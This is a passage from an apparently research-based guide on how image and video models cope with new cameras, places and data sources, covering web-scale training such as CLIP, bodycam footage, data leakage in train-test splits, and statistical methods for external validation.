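Two other methods helped little or not at all. One adds artificial images from imagined viewpoints to the fixed-camera data. It succeeded in 16.5% of attempts on average, compared with 14% for the plain model. The other gives the model each camera's position as an extra input. With varied cameras, it averaged 15%, compared with 20.5% for the plain model.

Rebuilding the view requires two cameras whose positions are known and adds about half a second to each prediction. It also worked poorly with small objects, such as a button, because the rebuilt image shifted slightly from moment to moment and had holes where something blocked the cameras' view. Sathua and colleagues used the same scene for training and testing, so they didn't measure how well the method works in a new room.

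### More views, 3D structure or one model per mounting

Sathua and colleagues argue that collecting many views and relying on the model to learn the geometry from them is inefficient. Their results support this for robots with 100 demonstrations per task, but adding views can work well with other data. In *The Moving Eye*, described earlier, training with a mix of still and moving cameras nearly doubled success when the camera moved, although the objects' positions also varied.

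The 15% figure is also weaker evidence against giving a model the camera's position than it seems. The method's designers recommend that consecutive demonstrations share some viewpoints, so that the model can separate a change of camera from a change of scene, but the robot data did not have this overlap.

The cattle results support training a separate model for each mounting position, provided that the cameras stay put. Separate models matched cows better than the combined model did, both within side views (42.2% vs. 37.0%) and within top views (99.6% vs. 93.5%). A farm that knows where each camera is mounted can choose the right model for it. But neither separate model is much good at matching a cow between a ceiling camera and a side camera, a task on which the combined model scored about 40%.

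Using a model trained on only one view is also risky if the view might change. Suppose a farm uses only the top-view model, but some of its searches match side-view images against a side-view gallery. By the scores above, the combined model would do better on average once those searches exceed about 19% of the total. For cameras that move all the time, such as those police officers wear, there is no single view to train a specialized model on.

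A team can also train a model on images from varied cameras first and then on images from its own cameras. Xia and colleagues trained on the full collection of street photographs and then on KITTI. Compared with training on KITTI alone, this reduced the average position error from 1.13 m to 0.93 m on KITTI's familiar roads and from 5.60 m to 5.07 m in new areas. Training on both datasets at once gave errors of 1.12 m and 5.43 m, respectively.

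Training a network on rendered cows before real ones doesn't always improve it. On one of the four real cattle datasets, it lowered the final score from 90% to about 84%, possibly because the real images often showed several animals partly hiding one another.

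## Whether training on billions of web images removes the limit

Most of the training sets described so far came from sources that a team chose, such as its own cameras or partner hospitals. Developers of general-purpose vision models instead collect images and their accompanying text from public web pages. CLIP, the vision-language model from several earlier experiments, was trained this way. It did far better than older networks on sketches, paintings and other images that don't look like ordinary photographs.

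### Two explanations for the same score

One explanation is that varied images teach a model features that still work in conditions missing from its training data. The other is that the web already contains most of the test conditions, so few of them are new to the model.

A test score alone can't show whether a model handles new conditions better or was trained on more of the tested conditions. Suppose a test covers ten conditions equally, such as snow, night and pencil sketches. Two models each get 90% right in conditions that their training data included and 50% in the others. The first, trained on two of the ten conditions, scores 58%, and the second, trained on nine, scores 86%. The second looks much more robust, even though both models are equally accurate in conditions that are new to them.

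Training on web images could improve a model by producing better features, or mainly by including more kinds of images. The difference matters to anyone whose images are rare on the web, such as those from a camera on a barn ceiling. Better features should improve the model's results on these images too, whereas wider coverage will help only to the extent that people post similar pictures.

CLIP had far more training images than older networks, learned from captions instead of fixed categories, and used a loss that rewarded matching each image with its own caption. According to Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Fang and colleagues (2022) traced CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training images and not to any of these three differences. Fang and colleagues did not establish what about the distribution helped.

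### Training CLIP without drawings

CLIP might have done well because it had trained on copies of the test images. A 2023 study removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But removing near-copies of the test sketches left other sketches in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that about 12% of the reduced set was still renditions, their term for sketches, paintings, graphics and similar depictions.

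They therefore set out to remove the whole category. They labelled 19,000 random images from a web collection of about 200 million as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it kept fine textures, such as fur or wood grain, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images, then set thresholds strict enough that 98% of the images each classifier accepted during validation were correct. At that threshold, the classifier for natural images missed more than half of them. From the full collection, it selected 57 million images, very few of which were drawings. A second classifier selected 16 million renditions.

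By the same strict standard, ImageNet contains about 5,000 renditions (0.4% of its 1.28 million images). Sketches were therefore rare in ImageNet but common in CLIP's training data, so the same test measured different things for the two models. In many of the standard test sets, at least 5% of the images belonged to the wrong category, and the researchers cleaned those sets too.

When the researchers trained CLIP on the natural photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that much of its apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from training on those styles. The smaller size of the photograph-only set might also have lowered the score, but Fang and colleagues' result makes that explanation unlikely.

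Coverage doesn't explain everything, because training on one category of image still gave some ability on the other. The experiment also tested only differences in style. The 57 million photographs cover many places and camera angles, so the result doesn't show how well CLIP would work at a camera height or in a kind of building missing from its training data.

### From one billion images to 100 billion

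If more web data helps by widening coverage, it should help most with things that are rare on the web. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested this with 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest dataset reported before. They removed harmful images, personal information and images that appeared in any of more than 90 common tests, but did not filter for quality or language.

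Random samples of 1% and 10% provided smaller sets of one billion and 10 billion pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so it saw each pair in the smallest set about 100 times, each pair in the middle set about ten times and each pair in the full set once. This kept the amount of computing equal. The error rates of the largest model, in per cent, included:

| Task | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
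|---|---|---|---|
| Name ImageNet objects | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Name Dollar Street objects | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Name GeoDE objects | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Name landmarks | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Identify bird species | 41.6 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| Guess where Dollar Street photos came from | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Guess the country of GeoDE photos | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| Guess the region of GeoDE photos | 54.6 | 47.6 | 44.7 |

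On the standard tests, which include ImageNet and the bird test, increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference overall (p = 0.9). Some results improved and others got worse. For example, error on a set of 101 everyday categories rose from 6.0% to 8.9%.

Wang and colleagues also put their mid-sized vision networks into PaliGemma, a larger model that describes images and answers questions about them, and trained it further on a range of tasks. In one version of the experiment, the average score was 73.6 with one billion pairs, 72.7 with 10 billion and 73.9 with 100 billion. After this further training, a hundredfold increase in web images had made almost no difference.

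Rare languages benefited more. Telugu, for instance, makes up less than 0.04% of the web, and the model's ability to match Telugu captions with images improved considerably. The larger set helps because it contains more different examples. An even rarer language that supplies 0.001% of the captions would have about 10,000 in the smallest set and a million in the largest. With equal computing, a model processes about a million captions in that language either way, but with the smallest set it goes through the same 10,000 a hundred times.

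The researchers also applied the reweighting described in the first section, raising the share of seven rare languages to 1% each. For a language at 0.001%, that means using each caption about a thousand times as often. The change improved results in those languages and on the cultural tests, with little loss elsewhere.

### Guessing the country and naming the object

Wang and colleagues group the Dollar Street, GeoDE and landmark tests together as measures of cultural diversity and report a significant gain for the group. They conclude that data on this scale is vital for inclusive systems. However, most of the gain came from guessing locations. When the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, error fell by 5.4, 2.6 and 2.9 percentage points on the three location tasks, and by 1.2, 0.1 and 1.3 points on the three naming tasks.

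The location result is not evidence that the model recognizes more of the world's household objects. A model can use the wall, the floor, the light or the writing on a package to guess where a photograph was taken, without recognizing the object in it. It could correctly guess that the photograph of the bar of soap from the earlier experiment was taken in Nepal and still label the soap as food. It could also label a toothbrush correctly but fail to identify the country.

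The two tests also differ in whether the model received examples. For locations, the researchers gave it ten labelled examples of each place. For objects, it had no examples and chose between written descriptions. Better location scores show that the model's features contain more information about a photograph's origin. That information can help a model adapt its answer to the setting, but a model can also use it as a shortcut, basing its answer on which hospital or camera an image came from.

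Part of the naming error may remain no matter how many images are added. For each training set, Wang and colleagues estimated the error floor, which is the error that would remain after unlimited training. The floor for guessing Dollar Street locations fell from 61.0% to 56.4% and then 52.5% as the set grew. The floor for naming Dollar Street objects stayed at about 44% with all three sets. We would expect the labelling problems that Nwatu and colleagues found in Dollar Street to produce an unchanging floor, although fitted floors are often unreliable. By comparison, the model's error in naming GeoDE objects was about 5%.

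### Where web images come from

More web images will fill a gap only if the web contains the missing kind of image. *Where Do Images Come From?* used English captions to estimate the geographic make-up of three large web collections, based on images of 20 common things such as houses, roads and flags. A language model picked out the place names in each caption, looked up candidates in a database of places, and chose a country. This helps with names like Cambridge, which could be in Britain or the United States. A separate classifier discarded pictures that didn't show the thing the caption mentioned.

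The United States, Britain and Canada supplied 48.0% of the images whose location could be identified. Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people, supplied 3.8%, and South America 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). In one of the collections, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions that named a place.

These shares cover only captions that mention a location, which may not be typical. Someone photographing their own kitchen in Ohio has little reason to write "Ohio", whereas a travel photographer usually names the country, so the true share of American images could be higher. The shares also vary widely with the language of the captions, and South America's was 26.4% in Spanish captions.

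The number of images from a country was only moderately related to their variety, so a large national share can consist of many pictures of similar houses.

### What quality filters remove

Web captions are often useless. A photograph of a dog, for example, may come with the text "IMG_0412" or an advertisement. Developers commonly use an existing model such as CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption, then discard pairs with low scores. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select five billion pairs with English captions. They also trained their own model to score the match and used it to select another set of the same size.

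Such filters usually raise scores on standard tests. But Wang and colleagues found that the filters disproportionately removed culturally specific material, and that the loss of diversity remained even when the models trained on far more data.

A plausible reason is that a filter can only recognize a good match between an image and its caption if the filtering model has learned the object. Suppose a caption correctly describes a woven sleeping mat, but CLIP was trained on few such mats and gives the pair a low score. The filter then discards the pair as if the caption were wrong. The next model trains on even fewer mats, and if developers use that model as a filter, it also discards correctly captioned mats. Restricting a collection to English causes a similar loss more directly, judging by the figures for South America.

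A team that chooses its filter by ImageNet accuracy would not notice any of this. Filtering out fewer images also keeps some captions that are wrong. Wang and colleagues' experiment with rare languages suggests a compromise of keeping unusual material and giving it more weight.

### Body-worn cameras

Some kinds of footage are rare on the public web wherever they come from. Police body-worn cameras produce enormous amounts of video, but departments publish little of it. The camera sits on an officer's chest, shakes when the officer runs, and often films people at arm's length in the dark.

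In September 2026, Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reported that AI models failed in one of four cases to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. For the underlying study, *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) collected 185 hours of public recordings from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labeled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute by whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

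The one-in-four figure is for the best of the 12 models, which were right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips. The worst were right 11% of the time. Even strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with "Weapon Out", one of the rarest and most important labels.

Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the failures to models being trained on video that is staged, well lit and clear. This explanation is reasonable, but the study tested finished models and did not vary their training data. The students could label the clips, so the clips presumably contain enough information for a person to find the answer. This makes it less likely that the models failed because the footage was too blurred.

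That leaves missing data and limits of the models themselves. Training a model further on clips from three of the four jurisdictions and testing it on the fourth would help separate the two. A large improvement would point to missing data. Testing the original models on clear, staged video of the same actions would also help, since a model that fails to recognize handcuffing in such video has a problem that isn't specific to body cameras.

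The models that Princeton Engineering named date from 2025 or earlier. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested three newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with their own system, which combined several models with GPT-5. They used 118 minutes of video from 27 public recordings by 16 British police forces. Each system had to list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times.

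A reported event counted as correct if it had the right type and its overlap with a real event was at least 0.3. Overlap is the time both intervals share divided by the total time they cover. If an officer handcuffs someone from second 10 to second 20 and the system reports seconds 15 to 25, the intervals share 5 seconds out of 15, so the overlap is about 0.33, just enough to count.

The best system had an F1 score of 63.1 out of 100. F1 falls when a system misses events or reports wrong ones. If there were 100 real events and a system reported 100, it would need to get about 63 right to reach this score. The combined system led on five of the six measures, but 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording, and it attributed 27.7% of the spoken lines to the wrong kind of speaker.

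These results aren't comparable with the 77% from the American footage, because finding and timing events is harder than recognizing them in a short clip. The recordings were also unusual, since most showed serious incidents that news outlets had published. Other AI models drafted the labels, and people corrected them. Because the videos were already public, some of the tested models may have trained on them, which would make the scores too high.

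All the systems did worse on long recordings and on noisy sound. Unfamiliar images can't easily explain the trouble with long recordings, because a fifteen-minute video looks much like a two-minute one from moment to moment. If a model loses track of events over time, more body-camera footage might not fix the problem. The trouble with noisy sound could come from a lack of training examples or from speech that nobody could make out.

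### Silhouettes

People easily recognize a cat from its black silhouette. In a September 2026 study in *iScience*, Kato, He and colleagues compared how well people and more than 200 neural networks recognize objects in altered pictures. They started with 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz (*KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026). Some versions kept only a black silhouette, and others only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which preserved its details but destroyed the overall outline.

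No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents this as a structural limit that more data or larger models would not remove.

The number of networks is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that data isn't the problem. Two hundred networks with different designs can share a weakness because they trained on similar photographs, in which fur nearly always accompanies a cat and the outline is rarely the only clue. Voss also reports that the researchers' leading hypothesis is about training, since texture and label occur together in millions of images, and that they suggest, as one remedy, using artificial data to train networks on shape first. Both the hypothesis and the remedy fit poorly with the claim.

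Other experiments confirm the gap and give more evidence about its causes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* used images that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. Five leading networks identified the object by shape in 35% of trials, compared with 87% for people. The comparison is imperfect because the people were told to go by shape or by texture, while the networks gave a probability for each answer. But even when naming either object counted as correct, the networks were right only 61% of the time.

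*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) provides the best evidence that data matters. It tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on objects shown as fragments of their outlines. Most of the models did barely better than chance, and only those trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance. Models with larger training sets also came closer to the human preference for fragments that followed the direction of the outline.

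Those models probably differed in size and training method as well as in data. The training method can matter by itself, according to *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025). It found that networks trained to fill in hidden parts of an image learn to group elements and separate objects from backgrounds in ways that resemble human perception. The paper attributes this partly to the training task, because filling in a hidden part requires information from the rest of the image.

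The result with five billion images has two possible explanations, as CLIP's success with sketches did. The models may have learned to use outlines in general, or they may have trained on pictures much like the test images, since a web collection of that size must include many logos, icons, line drawings and silhouettes. Researchers could find out which is right with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' method, by removing all such images from the collection, replacing them with the same number of photographs, and training the same network again. If the network still recognized objects by their outlines, it would have learned to do so from photographs alone.

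## Tests that hide or reveal the problem

A test shows how well a model will handle new people, places or cameras only if the test images come from sources that supplied none of the training data. Many published scores come from easier tests. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, reviewed 30 studies of models that sort photographs of waste. Twenty split their data at random, image by image, nine did not describe the split, and only one used a test set from a different day.

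### How a random split leaks

Fergus points out that one animal passing a camera trap typically triggers a burst of nearly identical frames, seconds apart. If a team splits its images at random, some frames from the burst go into the training set and others into the test set. Medical scans have the same problem, because neighbouring cross-sections, or slices, of a brain scan look alike. Such overlap is a form of data leakage, in which training uses information the model won't have in deployment.

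Leakage is almost certain when each source supplies many images. One widely used collection of brain-tumour scans contains 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 per patient. If a random fifth of the slices go into the test set, the probability that a test slice's 12 companions from the same patient all land there too, leaving none in the training set, is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined the official test set of a larger collection that includes some of these scans. Of the 201 test images that could be traced to a patient, 95.5% had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

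A model can then get the right answer by recognizing the patient. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested this with 200 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. In one experiment they replaced each person's diagnosis with a random one, so that the scans contained no information about the labels. The table gives the range of accuracy for three networks:

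| Data | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, real labels | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| 34 people, real labels | 54–57% | 99% |
| 200 people, random labels | 49–53% | 94–96% |

With random labels, the networks could beat chance only by recognizing people they had trained on, and they did so almost perfectly. The middle row matters most for anyone deciding how much data to collect. Training on 34 people instead of 200 left the networks little better than guessing on new people, but their scores on the slice split stayed the same or rose. A team that used the slice split would have concluded that 34 people were plenty. (Yagis and colleagues note that their networks overfitted heavily, and that better training might have narrowed the gap.)

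### Random and grouped splits compared

A grouped split puts all the images from one source in either the training set or the test set. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) compared grouped and random splits of the 3,064 tumour slices, using test sets of the same size and tumour mix. Four pre-trained networks scored 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher on the random split. One of them, ResNet50, scored 98.2% on the random split and 93.9% on the grouped one, so the random split understated its error rate by about 70%.

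Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices from other patients with slices from the test patients. They could not establish that the networks recognized individual patients, because only one of five planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and because the networks may have used the scanner and settings that slices from one patient share.

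Jahan and colleagues photographed 172 pieces of household and medical waste in northern Bangladesh, about 24 times each, and recorded which object every image showed. Under a random split, 155 of the objects appeared in both training and test sets. They also tested some models on another team's photographs from Dhaka:

| Model | Random split | New objects | New city |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, pre-trained | 100.0% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
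| MobileNetV3-L, pre-trained | 100.0% | 97.9% | 83.0% |
| MobileNetV3-L, no pre-training | 98.2% | 79.5% | not tested |
| Small custom network, no pre-training | 96.9% | 81.4% | 55.8% |

The first two columns give the average F1 score across 23 classes, and the last gives accuracy on the 11 classes that both collections share. MobileNetV3-L without pre-training was less than two points behind the pre-trained version on the random split but 18 points behind on new objects, where it missed about 13% of the medical waste.

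Splitting the data by object revealed almost no drop in the pre-trained models' performance, which fell sharply only when they were tested on images from a new city. A grouped split measures the effect of only one kind of novelty, so a split by object can miss the effect of a new place.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a small detector for search drones. It located 32.7% of people in thermal images on the published split, but 12.3% when whole recordings were kept out of training. The researchers had to infer the recordings from frame numbers and call the comparison exploratory. In one release of another dataset, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. Locations that seemed to occur only in the test set were training locations under different codes.

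Overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate a score. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) found that keeping each video entirely in either the training or the test set lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. In *BhopalMLS* (2026), a dataset of laser scans of city streets, average scores differed by at most a third of a point between test scenes that overlapped the training area and those that didn't. But a team can't know whether its own score is inflated until it tests on a grouped split.

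### How to split by source

Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding what will be new in deployment before choosing the split. If the deer detector will run only on its two original cameras, a test on later weeks from those cameras is appropriate. If it will run on new cameras, whole cameras have to stay out of training. The procedure is then:

1. Record the source of every image, and merge sources that belong together. Both eyes of one patient form one source, as do two codes for the same location.
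2. Assign whole sources to the training, validation or test set, starting with the rarest classes. Fergus placed the rarest species first, so that common species could not fill the test set before it contained any rare ones.
3. Choose the model's settings and threshold without using the test sources.
4. Test once, and report a score for each source as well as the average.

If no record of sources exists, software can group images that look nearly identical. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) reduces each image to a 64-bit code and groups images whose codes differ from a central image's code by at most six bits. By that measure, a random split of its photographs of computer hardware would leave 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. This method catches copies and photographs taken in quick succession, but it misses different-looking scan slices from the same patient. *Monte Carlo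 Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) used it on brain-tumour images whose file names contained no patient numbers. Accuracy was about 96%, compared with 98.9% for an earlier version of the project that used a random split, but some patients may still have had images in both the training and test sets.

Splitting the data by time alone doesn't show how well a model will work in new places. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tested a model that separates an image into surface colour and lighting, and measured how closely its output matched the right answer. The model scored 17.65 decibels with a random split and 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, which still showed the same characters, materials and lights. On new scenes, it scored 16.16.

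Grouping the validation set by source can produce a worse model when there are few sources. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy*, Regmi and Jha (2026) trained 19 networks on images from swallowable cameras. They used a validation set to decide when to stop training, and compared a randomly chosen set with one made of four separate videos. On test videos that shared nothing with training, 13 of the 19 networks scored higher with the random validation set, though many of the differences were small. This is probably because the four validation videos could not be used for training. Those videos also contained only six of the 11 classes, because the other five classes came from one or two videos each. When sources are this scarce, keeping the test set separate matters more than keeping the validation set separate.

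### Leaving one source out, and external validation

Leave-one-source-out testing uses each source in turn as the test set. With five hospitals, a team trains five models, each on data from four hospitals, and tests each model on the remaining one. The team uses every hospital's data for both training and testing, and gets five scores instead of one. However, the scores come from models trained on four hospitals, and the final model will normally train on all five.

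The sources may differ in more ways than the team wants to test. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) used images from three groups of farm sites, and one driving environment occurred mostly at a single group. Leaving that group out of training also removed most images of that environment. The study repeated the test using only rice paddies, which were evenly spread across the sites, so that only the site changed.

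In external validation, a team should set the threshold before testing the model at the new institution, because thresholds often fail in new places. At new locations, one of Venkat and Anjali's detectors produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as its threshold was set to allow. If a team adjusts its model after seeing the external results, that institution has become part of development, and the next test needs a different institution.

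Reporting a model's score on its worst source, such as one hospital or one group of people, prevents a good average from hiding a failure. That score is unreliable if it comes from too few images. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at each of 50 sites, and a team tests 20 images per site. There is an 89% probability that at least one site will score 75% or less by chance alone. The worst score also tends to fall as a team tests more sites, so the worst score from five sites will not be the worst in deployment.

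### How certain an average over five sites is

Suppose a model scores 96%, 94%, 91%, 88% and 71% at five held-out sites, with 1,000 images from each. The mean is 88%. If the 5,000 images were independent, the 95% interval around it would extend this far on either side:

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 5,000) = 0.009, or 0.9 points

But images from one site resemble each other, so the sites are the independent units. The standard deviation of the five scores is 9.97 points. For five values, the multiplier that gives 95% confidence is 2.776 instead of 1.96, and the interval is

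2.776 × 9.97 / √5 = 12.4 points

either side. The average over all such sites could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 100%. In terms of effective sample size, the 5,000 images are worth about 53 independent ones, and another 1,000 from each site would hardly change the interval.

That interval describes the average over many sites. A landowner who wants to know how the model will do at one new site faces more uncertainty:

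2.776 × 9.97 × √(1 + 1/5) = 30.3 points

So the model could score below 60% there. Both calculations assume that site scores follow a bell curve, which five scores with one very low value can't confirm. (The upper limit of the first interval is actually 100.4%, a sign that the assumption is rough.)

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead, which makes no such assumption. They draw sources at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the original set. They then recalculate the score, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Jahan and colleagues resampled their 172 objects and got an interval of 94.5% to 99.4% for ConvNeXt-T's score of 98.8%. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a study of camera-trap alerts, resampled 5,632 groups of images, each from one camera site or, in a dataset that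 did not identify its sites, from one sequence. With only five sites, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. For the scores above, it is about 79% to 94%, partly because the bootstrap can never draw a site that scored below 71%.

Comparing two models takes less data when both are tested on the same sites, because some sites are hard for both. Venkat and Anjali tested a detector at 15 sites, alone and with a second model that rechecked its 16 best candidates. Adding the second model raised the share of people found from 44.9% to 53.7%. The intervals for these two rates overlapped widely, but the interval for the difference at the same sites was 2.4 to 12.5 percentage points, which excludes zero.

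### How many sites can rule out frequent failures

A team may care more about how many sites will fail than about the average. It first has to define failure, for example as accuracy below 80%. If 10% of all sites would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen sites all pass is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 sites and 4.7% for 29. So if 29 random sites all pass, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of all sites would fail.

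| Claim, with 95% confidence | Sites needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 45.1% of sites would fail | 5 |
| Fewer than 10% would fail | 29 |
| Fewer than 5% would fail | 59 |
| Fewer than 1% would fail | 299 |

Five sites is a respectable number for a medical study, but a model that succeeds at all five could still fail at 40% of all sites. If the model fails at one test site, the team needs to test 46 sites in total to claim that it fails at fewer than 10% of sites overall. These claims hold only if the test sites are chosen at random from those where the model will run.

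### ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and WILDS

Few teams can visit 29 sites, so researchers have built public tests whose images differ from the training data. One is ImageNetV2, the 2019 replication of ImageNet's test set described in the first section. ObjectNet, released the same year, contains photographs that people took of household objects at home, with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on it. On the tissue slides in WILDS, the 2020 collection introduced earlier, models trained with standard methods were 93.2% accurate at the hospitals in the training data and 70.3% accurate at another hospital.

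Models trained on web images have since closed much of the gap on the two tests of everyday objects. In 2022 the image-text model CoCa scored about 81% on ImageNetV2 and 83% on ObjectNet. Researchers still use ImageNetV2 to compare new models, as *IronViT* (2026) does, but a high score is no longer strong evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar conditions. Phone photographs of household objects at odd angles are common on the web, so training may cover the test conditions well. WILDS remains closer to the problem that most teams face, because it tests models on data from sources that were left out of training entirely.

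### Accuracy on the line

With these tests, researchers could check whether a model's score on familiar data predicts its score after a shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models on both kinds of data. For many shifts, including new wildlife cameras and new satellite images, the models lay close to a straight line when their accuracy on shifted data was plotted against their accuracy on familiar data. The line appears after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy to the matching point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28.

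Suppose the line for some shift is

probit(shifted accuracy) = probit(familiar accuracy) − 0.5

A model with 80% accuracy on familiar data should then get about 63% after the shift, and one with 90% should get about 78%. The second model stays ahead, but both lose more than 10 percentage points. A line like this helps a team choose between models, but it doesn't show that the chosen model is safe to deploy.

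Effective robustness is the distance above the line. If the model with 90% on familiar data gets 83% after the shift, its effective robustness is 5 points. This separates models that lose less accuracy than expected from models that are just more accurate overall. CLIP was well above the line on several ImageNet shifts, but training it without drawings showed that a model can get there by training on the test conditions. Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the line.

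For chest X-rays, models' scores on images from their training source tend to track their scores on outside collections fairly well. *STAMP* compared 44 models trained on NIH images. On the probit scale, their NIH scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.83 with their scores on three external collections, but at only 0.45 with those on a fourth, which covered only pneumonia.

Miller and colleagues found weaker relations between scores on familiar and new data for the tissue slides in WILDS and for some kinds of artificial image damage. A line is also useless when the familiar scores are nearly equal, as with the 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Shortcuts can reverse the relation, and appeared to do so when Zech and colleagues made pneumonia rates differ between the training hospitals. In Regmi and Jha's study, the network that ranked first on the original test came tenth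 of 19 on images from an Indian hospital, and the one that ranked 15th came third. The Indian test used only eight of the 11 classes, which may account for some of the reordering.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labelling images from a new site is expensive, so several methods estimate a model's accuracy there from unlabelled images. One method counts confident answers. Suppose a model is right on 90% of labelled images from familiar sites, and 90% of its confidence scores on those images are above 0.7. If only 75% of its scores are above 0.7 at the new site, the method estimates an accuracy of 75% there.

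The estimate is too high if the model is confidently wrong, as a deer detector would be if it relied on a fence. *ALSA* (2025) reports that its method kept the average error of such estimates below 10% on every dataset tested, which none of the older methods did. It also notes that no method can be right under all conditions. The two eye clinics with different referral rules are an example, because only labels could reveal the difference between them.

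*STAMP* goes further and uses no images from the new site at all. It measures how much a model's outputs differ between two images that should get similar answers, such as consecutive X-rays of one patient or two photographs of the same kind of object. It then compares this with the difference between random pairs:

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference for matched pairs) / (average squared difference for random pairs)

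If the averages are 0.05 and 0.25, the result is 0.8. A high value means the outputs depend mostly on the patient or object and little on incidental changes between images.

Ranking the 44 X-ray models by this number came close to ranking them by external performance, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.86 on three collections. On the pneumonia collection, the correlation was only 0.31, but it rose to 0.66 with a version that used only the pneumonia output. For 27 ImageNet models tested on ObjectNet, the correlation was 0.98.

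For X-rays, the existing NIH test score predicted external performance about as well as STAMP did. STAMP's correlations with the three external scores were 0.71 to 0.76 on the probit scale, slightly but not significantly lower than those of the NIH score. STAMP did add some information about which models would fall above or below the line. For natural images, it remained informative after accounting for ImageNet accuracy, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.95.

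STAMP also can't detect a shortcut that is present in every image it uses. In the two-cue example, a model that relies only on the fence and a model that relies only on the deer each give the same output for every deer image from the original cameras, so both would get a perfect value of 1. The method can help shortlist models, but it predicts their order, not their accuracy, and a team still needs labelled images from new sources.

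### Matching new patients to the old ones

Even with labels, a drop at a new hospital is hard to interpret. The model may do worse on the kinds of patient it was trained on, or the hospital may simply treat more difficult patients. Suppose 80% of the patients in the development data were routine cases and 20% were complex, and the model was wrong on 5% and 20% of them respectively, or 8% overall. At two new hospitals, 60% of patients are complex:

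| | Error, routine | Error, complex | Overall error | Error after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 5% | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| Hospital B | 12.5% | 15% | 14% | 13% |

Ordinary external validation gives an error of 14% at both hospitals. Matching weights each routine patient by 2 (80% divided by 40%) and each complex patient by a third (20% divided by 60%) to restore the mix of patients in development. Hospital A's error then returns to 8%, so the change in patients explains the whole increase. At Hospital B most of the increase remains, because the model does worse there on familiar cases.

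*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of comparison for patients who differ in many ways at once. The method uses an autoencoder, a network trained on the development data to compress each patient's record and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder reconstructs unusual patients' records poorly, so a large reconstruction error marks a new patient as unfamiliar. A hospital can share the autoencoder without sharing its patients' records.

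They tested the approach on 10,693 heart-valve patients at five Dutch hospitals, leaving out each hospital in turn and predicting deaths within 30 days. At four hospitals, the model did worse than in internal validation. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared at three. The gap remained larger at the fourth, which suggests a problem with the model itself or a different relation between patients' characteristics and deaths.

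Prediction error also rose as patients became less familiar, and it rose sharply for the least familiar tenth at one hospital. That tenth is about 200 people, and perhaps eight of them would die at the hospital's average death rate. Error was measured as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. This measure tends to be larger in groups where more people die, so some of the rise may reflect sicker patients rather than a worse model.

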